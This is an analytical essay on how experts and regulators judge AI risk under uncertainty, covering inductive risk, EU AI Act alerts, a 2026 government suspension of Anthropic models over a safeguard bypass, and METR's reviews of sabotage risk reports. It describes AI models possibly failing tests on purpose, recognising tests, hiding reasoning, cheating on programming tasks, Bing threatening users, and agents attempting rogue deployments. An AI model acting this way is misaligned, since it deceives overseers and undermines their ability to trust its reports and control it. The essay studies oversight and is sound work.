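Synthesis panels are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can draw that line, and the main argument against it concerns inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Richard Rudner set out the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

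1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner pointed out that we would want much more certainty before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He argued that the usual significance levels in statistics are also choices about how much certainty to require, since a 5% level means accepting a particular risk of error.

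If Rudner is right, a panel must decide whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse before it can state flatly that AI does or doesn't help novices make biological weapons. The UN panel's members must have thought the evidence was good enough when they wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make such weapons. A government more worried about false alarms might have required stronger evidence.

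#### Reporting only probabilities

Jeffrey rejected Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should do neither, because they cannot know how people will use the answer. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The same test results could justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, so a single verdict on whether it was safe would be wrong for either the vet or the doctor. If the scientist reports a probability instead, each of them can decide based on how bad a mistake would be for their own patients.

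This suits a panel that writes for every government in the world. The panel could also publish the break-even ratio, (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that the danger is real. At 7% the ratio is about 13, so a government should act if it thinks missing the danger would be more than 13 times as bad as acting needlessly. The panel can calculate this ratio without judging whether it is high or low.

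Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can avoid value judgements by reporting probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 7% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 7%, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not "accept" claims about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that these might be fatal to it. AI panels have a version of the same problem, because someone has to choose how to combine the experts' estimates before the panel can report a probability.

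#### Choices made earlier in the research

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research, including the choice of methods and the description of data. Her examples come from studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. A pathologist looking at a borderline slide of rat liver has to decide whether to record a tumour. Recording every borderline case makes the study less likely to miss a real hazard but more likely to cause a false alarm.

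People who grade AI tests make similar decisions. Suppose a model clearly fails 47 of 50 attempts at a dangerous task and gives nearly right answers on the other three. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 6% if the grader counts those three as failures and about 15% if the grader counts them as successes. With a decision threshold of 10%, the grader's choice could determine the outcome, and an official who saw only the final score would not know about it.

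Douglas's argument implies that a panel cannot keep values out of its work by being careful in its conclusions, because its sources already contain value judgments. The panel can still find out which conclusions those judgments favor, for example by asking evaluators how they scored borderline answers and whether the opposite rule would change the result.

#### Hedging

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the older ideal, in which moral and political values play no part in justifying scientific findings. He argues that scientists can avoid difficult decisions about what to accept by stating their uncertainty openly and hedging a claim, perhaps with a range or a condition, until hardly anyone could doubt it. For example, a panel could write that if the harmless laboratory tasks are as hard as the real ones, mid-2025 models did not triple novices' success rate. Readers can accept that claim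 whatever they think about the consequences of being wrong.

Betz took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as his model. In a reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, the philosopher Stephen John argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. Hedging also makes claims less informative. "AI may or may not help novices" is certain to be true but useless to a minister. Somebody has to decide how much hedging is enough, and that again depends on whether it is worse to mislead the minister or to leave the minister uninformed.

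Hedging is still worthwhile because it makes the value judgements smaller and easier to see. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science‑Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests handling the remaining ones openly, with advisers stating social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and preparing several policy packages that serve different goals. An AI panel might write that a government has reason to require safeguards now if it puts preventing a biological attack far above convenience for researchers, and reason to wait for a larger trial if its priorities are the opposite. Both statements are relevant to policy without prescribing a government's priorities.

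### Who has to prove what

A developer deciding whether to add safeguards has to set its own threshold for evidence. It can wait for evidence that its model is dangerous, or add safeguards unless it has evidence that the model is safe. The choice matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose that after 50 failed attempts there is still a 9% chance that a model is capable and failed on purpose. A company that acts only when danger is more likely than not would release the model without more safeguards, while one that wants to be 95% sure of safety would add them.

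In 2025 the leading companies moved towards requiring evidence of safety. In April, OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). It expected them to cross that threshold soon. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having crossed its biology threshold, though it said it lacked definitive evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe "could not rule out" cases of this kind.

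The decision rule supports these choices. Needless safeguards require engineering work and block some requests from legitimate biologists, whereas a missed danger could lead to an epidemic. The companies had to decide before the results of that same summer's novice trial were in, and those results were inconclusive, so they do not show that the companies were wrong.

The phrase "could not rule out" doesn't specify how much doubt is acceptable. No set of tests can rule out every possibility that a model would help a novice, so unless a company says how much doubt it will tolerate, it can apply the phrase to any model or withhold it from any model. A usable standard would require the company to state, before testing, what result would be reassuring enough.

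A company must also decide when it has enough evidence to rule out a risk. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that are not novel. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a step change in advance.

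That doubt applies more to the next model than to this one. A company can watch scores approach a threshold when abilities grow gradually, as OpenAI did in early 2025, but it may get no such warning if abilities jump between models, and a comfortable margin on the last model gives little protection. Novel weapons are also harder to test for than known ones, because evaluators have no established answer to compare the model's work with and cannot safely build what it proposes. The evidence is therefore weakest at the threshold where a mistake would do the most harm and where, by the logic of the decision rule, a smaller probability should be enough to trigger action.

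### What European law requires

#### A qualified alert

Article 90 of the EU's AI Act allows the scientific panel to send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The panel has to describe the relevant facts and give its reasons.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which makes sense because an alert restricts nothing by itself. The AI Office decides whether to investigate, so a mistaken alert mainly wastes some work, though it could also damage the developer's reputation if it became known. The requirement that the risk be concrete and identifiable limits alerts more. A general worry that models are becoming too capable would not qualify, even if every member shared it.

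The draft rules for the EU's scientific panel required a qualified majority to issue an alert. *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, argued that this was too strict, because an alert does not automatically trigger any action, and that deadlock could keep important information from the AI Office. The panel now needs only a simple majority.

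A majority vote can still hide a strong minority concern. For example, the five members of a panel might put the chance of a serious risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. If they all think 10% is enough for a "reason to suspect", only two vote for the alert and it fails, although the average estimate is almost 16%. If they all think 5% is enough, three vote for it and it passes. The Act does not define the phrase as a probability, so members could disagree about the evidence, the standard, or both, and the vote count would not show which. The panel could reduce this confusion by recording each member's estimate before the vote.

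#### Proportionality

EU law also limits how much evidence a regulator may demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be necessary and suitable for its aim, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, published in *Science* in February 2026) proposes how to apply this principle to AI testing. Both lead authors work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

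In their method, a test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. They propose four criteria:

- It is realistic, so it reflects the conditions that an attacker would face.
- It is sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, which a test that every model passes or every model fails cannot do.
- It is specific to the risk in question.
- It is rigorous by the standards of measurement science.

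A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. Burden includes the cost of building and running the test and how far it intrudes on the provider's business. The regulator then weighs how informative the test is against its burden, taking into account how risky the model appears and how large the provider is. The regulator should also consider whether the provider created its own constraints. For example, a provider that chose an early launch date would have a weak claim that it had no time for a longer test.

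Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

| Test | What the model faces | Burden | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Code segments with planted flaws, pointed out in advance | Low | Screening, because failure is informative and success is only a weak warning |
| BountyBench | A range of tasks closer to professional security work | Several systems to set up, and higher running costs | Showing at which stage a model fails |
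| CyberGym | A large and varied set of flaws, from discovery to exploitation | Apparently the highest | Firmer statistical conclusions |

All three tests can be necessary, since each provides a level of information that the others could provide only with more effort. A regulator might require the easiest test first and move to the harder ones only if the result is worrying or unclear. The EU's precautionary principle gives the regulator a strong reason to continue testing until it is adequately confident in the risk estimate.

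The first stage requires little work, but it is also the method's weak point. Mougan and colleagues reason that a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed in the real world. This is sound if the model was trying. But a model that failed deliberately, or because the testers set it up badly, would also avoid the harder tests. The regulator would therefore need evidence of genuine effort at the first stage, which would add to the work that stage requires.

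The method barely covers the decision the test is meant to inform, although the test's value depends on that decision. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test would lower that to 2.3% if the model failed and raise it to 64% if it passed. If the regulator requires safeguards above a 5% chance, the test is worth running because its result determines whether they are required. If the threshold is 1%, the regulator would require safeguards whatever the result, and only a more demanding test could show that they were unnecessary.

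Mougan and colleagues, who work for a regulator, acknowledge that nobody yet has good methods for comparing the information from different tests or for weighing it against burden. The final choice requires what they call "a scientifically grounded normative judgment", which is close to Rudner's conclusion.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Politicians and researchers who call for "evidence-based AI policy" often want a high threshold for new rules. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers are to pursue "highly committal" policies in response. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a similar argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash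 Kapoor go further, arguing that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to check them against. If they are right, governments have no probability to put into the decision rule.

The best reason for a high standard of evidence is that a strict law is costly if it turns out to be unnecessary, and often hard to repeal, so C1 in the decision rule is large.

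*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is biased towards reassurance. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure easily, and many have received money from the industry. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986, and nine successes in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight.

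They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries asked for more evidence as a way to delay regulation, and that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. This is a good reason to check calls for more evidence carefully, but a self-interested call can still be correct.

Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive rules restrict what companies may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process rules require companies to record or report information, as nutrition labeling rules do. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence and cost much less if the danger proves small. They list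 15 objectives for such rules, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which Newsom requested after his veto. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, and point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm. They also recommend policies that generate evidence. Both sides could support a duty to report incidents before anyone has proved that they are dangerous.

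They would still differ over how soon to restrict a model. Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden of gathering evidence. They call the risk of extra paperwork from a registration rule "practically negligible", which is fair for registration, but an independent assessment of a frontier model demands much more. They answer that the major developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. Smaller companies have made no such promise, and for them a proportionality test seems more useful than a general assurance that process rules are light.

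### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to shut off two AI models, on evidence that the public could not assess. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

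According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible way around the safeguards. The source turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack.

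Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, even its small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, so withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm and the order would be hard to justify at any probability.

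Anthropic also argued that every company's safeguards have narrow gaps of this kind, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. If testers expect to find a narrow gap in any model, finding one in Fable 5 is weak evidence that it is unusually dangerous. A universal bypass, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, would be much stronger evidence, and Anthropic says nobody had found one.

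Almost all of this comes from the company that lost business, including its statement that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were extremely strong. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same case in an open letter, and quotes an anonymous White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials may have had other evidence, or feared that the technique would work on more dangerous tasks. A short suspension while they investigated might have been reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell because the government published neither its evidence nor the standard it applied.

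The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed the decision, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. As a result, users also have more harmless requests blocked during ordinary programming. Anthropic chooses the threshold at which its classifiers block a request, and deliberately sets it to stop some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through.

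Anthropic concedes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a finding. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for scoring a bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A shared scale would let officials and companies describe a finding in the same terms, but governments would still have to choose the score at which to withdraw a model.

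Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the approvals that followed were an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. The Atlantic Council article proposes a legal standard instead. Before suspending a widely used model, the executive branch would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to committees in both chambers of Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence supported renewal.

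The written finding would give Congress something to check, and the expiry date would limit the harm from a mistaken order, which makes it easier to justify acting on incomplete evidence. But requiring *ongoing* harm sets the threshold too high for the worst risks. A government with strong evidence that a model could help someone start an epidemic would have to wait until people were being hurt. A better test would let officials act on a well-supported probability of severe harm, provided they state the probability, the evidence behind it and what they expect the suspension to prevent.

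## How outside reviewers check a developer's reading of its evidence

Much of what developers know about their own models is confidential. Anthropic has let METR read confidential material behind its risk reports and publish an opinion on whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. METR explains its reasons point by point, so a regulator can see which arguments it doubted and how much each doubt mattered.

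### What a METR review contains

METR picks out the main claims in the developer's argument and rates each one on three scales:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether the developer explains its evidence clearly, or leaves gaps that it could easily fill.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the developer is realistic about how strong the evidence is.
- **Agreement:** whether METR thinks the evidence strongly supports the claim, counting evidence from other sources as well as the developer's.

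METR then lists its disagreements and grades them. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but does not change the main conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. METR lists no critical issues in any of its reviews of Anthropic.

METR also checks the passages the developer redacts before publication. It asks how much the developer removed, whether the stated reasons are true, whether the public loses more than the company gains, and whether the missing text is relevant to any of METR's disagreements. In the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found all five redactions reasonable. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm, and that one of the four passages labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.

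Besides the redacted text, METR read a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about Opus 4.6. Some of those answers do not appear in the risk report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included them. A reader therefore knows that the redactions were reasonable, but not whether the report omitted anything else it should have included.

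| Review | Anthropic's claim | Main evidence | METR's main objection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 pilot | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Capability tests, alignment tests, behaviour in use | Too much confidence that the tests would reveal hidden goals | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6, 11 February version | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Alignment tests, a staff survey | The tests may miss problems, and little evidence limits what the model can do | Agrees, with one supporting claim uncertain |
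| Opus 4.6, 3 March version | The same | The same, better explained | The same two objections, with fewer smaller ones | The same |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Risk from automated research is very low | A survey of 16 staff | The survey provides little evidence about the level of risk | Agrees, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's pilot report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

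The main objection in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is that Anthropic inferred too much from its models' inability to hide their reasoning on hard tasks. A model might still hide its reasoning on an easy task, and recognising a test may be easy. METR therefore thought Anthropic was too confident that its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, would have exposed a problem. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because these models had limited abilities and experience with earlier models was reassuring.

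During the review, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, like the one it had used with OpenAI, asking the company to confirm assumptions that the argument depended on. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

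METR tried to verify other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had done only one interview when it published, and that employee's account matched Anthropic's in substance. METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing it used to train each successive model. A developer could probably have misled METR if it wanted to.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between the two versions, but readers of the final review cannot see most of what the company fixed.

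### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6: the draft it first received and the version Anthropic wrote after reading METR's comments. Anthropic argued in the report that an alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. The first claim offers little reassurance unless the second is also true.

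METR was "uncertain" about the second claim. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the model could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not studied closely enough how this affected the model's behaviour. The assessment had also missed some less serious misbehaviour. For example, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five when it measured their time horizons, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but an assessment that missed some misbehaviour may have missed other kinds too.

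The same doubt affected Anthropic's case on three of the eight routes from sabotage to catastrophe it had examined. Its case on those three relied partly on the alignment assessment, and METR only "mostly" agreed with it.

METR's second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The company relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees and made few predictions that a test could prove wrong. METR thought it was still feasible to establish such a limit with tests.

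Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

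METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In its review of the March version, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. It also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals. It kept both major objections and the "uncertain" rating. Anthropic had clarified its reasoning in three weeks, but most of the remaining significant issues would take new experiments to resolve.

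METR recommends reading the February review because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. A regulator should probably do the same, since that version is better evidence of how well Anthropic interprets its own results than the March version, which Anthropic wrote with METR's help.

### A sound conclusion on inadequate evidence

The May 2026 review covers a different argument from Anthropic, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by fully automating research in key fields because it was not capable of that. The model already scored near the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on its staff survey. It reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

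METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems with the survey:

- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
- Five people first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but it did not follow up in the same way with those whose answers were reassuring, so the exercise could only make the model look less capable.
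- Part of the survey asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards reassuring answers.
- METR's own trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. Nobody could have found this small error from the published summary.

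METR also questioned whether the survey supported the conclusion. A model that carried out all the experiments while people still chose what to study would fall short of full automation, but it could speed up AI development enough to cause the same dangers. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields without giving evidence that it would be automated first.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any key field. METR said it would "likely disagree" based on the evidence in the original risk report alone.

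#### Why a regulator needs both statements

An example with invented numbers shows how a conclusion can be sound even when one argument for it is weak. Suppose a regulator initially puts the chance that a model can automate research at 10%. A survey like Anthropic's would be reassuring 70% of the time if the model could do this and 95% of the time if it could not. After a reassuring survey, the chance is still about 7.6%. The model then spends several months in public use, and nobody reports any automated research. If the model were capable, there would be no such reports only 5% of the time, so the chance falls to 0.4%. It would have fallen to about 0.6% without the survey, so the survey made little difference.

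Since METR agrees with the conclusion, the regulator has little reason to restrict Opus 4.6. But METR's criticism of the evidence matters for the next model, because a company deciding whether to release a new model, or to let its own staff use it, won't have months of public experience to draw on. If the regulator in the example requires safeguards above a 5% chance, it should require them for a new model when the only evidence is a reassuring survey.

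A regulator told only that METR agreed might accept another staff survey next time. If it were told only that the evidence was inadequate, it might restrict a model that posed little risk.

METR's grading scale makes it easy to miss weaknesses in a developer's own argument. An issue counts as critical only if it affects METR's view of the conclusion, so good outside evidence keeps an issue out of that category however weak the developer's argument is. METR acknowledges that without such evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the issues critical. A separate rating for the developer's evidence would make these weaknesses clearer.

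METR began the review on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### The *Frontier Risk Report*

In its *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reached its own conclusion instead of reviewing a developer's. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' full written reasoning. They also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR combined this with its own tests, public research and an exercise in which one of its staff probed Anthropic's defences from inside the company.

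The report assesses whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them).

METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security measures. METR was judging what could happen and did not claim that it had. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

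Before publication, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential facts METR could use. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. This gave METR more independence than it had in its reviews of the Opus 4.6 risk reports, when Anthropic could veto publication.

METR acknowledges that a company could withdraw without any announcement, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. This resembles the problem of unpublished drug trials, because a company with bad results would have had the most reason to leave. METR also acknowledges that companies could remove or anonymise confidential details, and that it flagged this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

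METR also wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. It disputed redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason to, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly supported nor very relevant to the main question. Each choice is defensible on its own, but all of them favour the companies, so the report probably makes the four look somewhat better than the full evidence would.

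### Assessors inside the companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would work inside their offices. Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. The fullest account of OpenAI's terms covers the work in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a study of whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them.

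| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Most internal systems | Agreed models, questions and periods, with the relevant code, data and training results |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material withheld for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team as colleagues | Only employees OpenAI has approved, unless OpenAI is involved |
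| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo can publish independent conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes in support |

Anthropic withholds the model architecture because the assessors may also work with its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that, for the same reason, Anthropic keeps the six assessors apart even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has promised Apollo not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to check because Apollo may not know what other information OpenAI has.

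METR's terms are not typical for Anthropic's assessors. The company plans three levels of access, and assessors on the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report at that level. Assessors on the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public.

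The other OpenAI projects are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR is looking at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Goodfire helps find faults during training. Its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allow the company to redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay gives OpenAI time to fix a security flaw, but an official deciding whether to allow a model's launch can't use a finding published after it.

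OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the agreements fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

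#### Whether access improves judgement

Apollo Research, which wants assessors present early in development, also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Assessors cannot learn about these procedures by testing the model alone.

METR's reviews offer more direct support. With access to confidential material and the chance to ask questions, METR learned of the doubtful answer about training pressure, the miscounted survey response and the flawed experiments on side tasks. Access also helped Anthropic. METR had been concerned that Anthropic's training tasks might reward models for seeking power, and an automated scan for such incentives had failed on 4% of the tasks. After Anthropic shared more results and explained that people had checked the tasks the scan missed, METR downgraded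 the issue from significant to minor.

Readers have to trust METR's judgment that these private answers were good enough. The more an assessor relies on confidential evidence, the more its independence matters.

#### Dependence on the companies reviewed

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that assessors should hold no equity in the company they assess. A more difficult problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them. An assessor that needs access for its work has reason to avoid losing it, even if the company doesn't pay it. The companies can also bargain over terms. In September, Amodei said that outsiders should publish key findings without editorial control. But according to sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were seeking strict control over what assessors could publish as late as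 5 October. Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its negotiations, and OpenAI denies seeking approval over full reports.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator, the bank cannot send them away, and their teams are far larger. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects such a small team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Other practitioners in the article welcomed the arrangement, and Krell preferred it to having no assessors.

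METR's findings are still useful even though it depends on developers for access. A reviewer that wants to keep its access is more likely to soften criticism than to invent it, so a regulator should give more weight to METR's objections than to its reassurances. METR also called Anthropic's evidence inadequate when the company could have blocked the review. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders might have noticed if no review had appeared.

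The company's own governance could reduce the problem, but so far it has done little. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The most reliable remedy would be for a regulator to choose the assessors and set their terms. Until then, regulators can at least ask each assessor which documents, models and interviews it requested and which of these the developer refused. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and that assessors disclose limits on their access. Apollo's agreement already lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

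## How uncertainty is worded and what readers understand

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". An official could read that as one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and the wording is consistent with either. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have tried to solve this problem by agreeing in advance on what their words mean.

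### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies should be considered "a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a few days later a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, was thinking of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged between 80 to 20 against an attack and 80 to 20 in favour.

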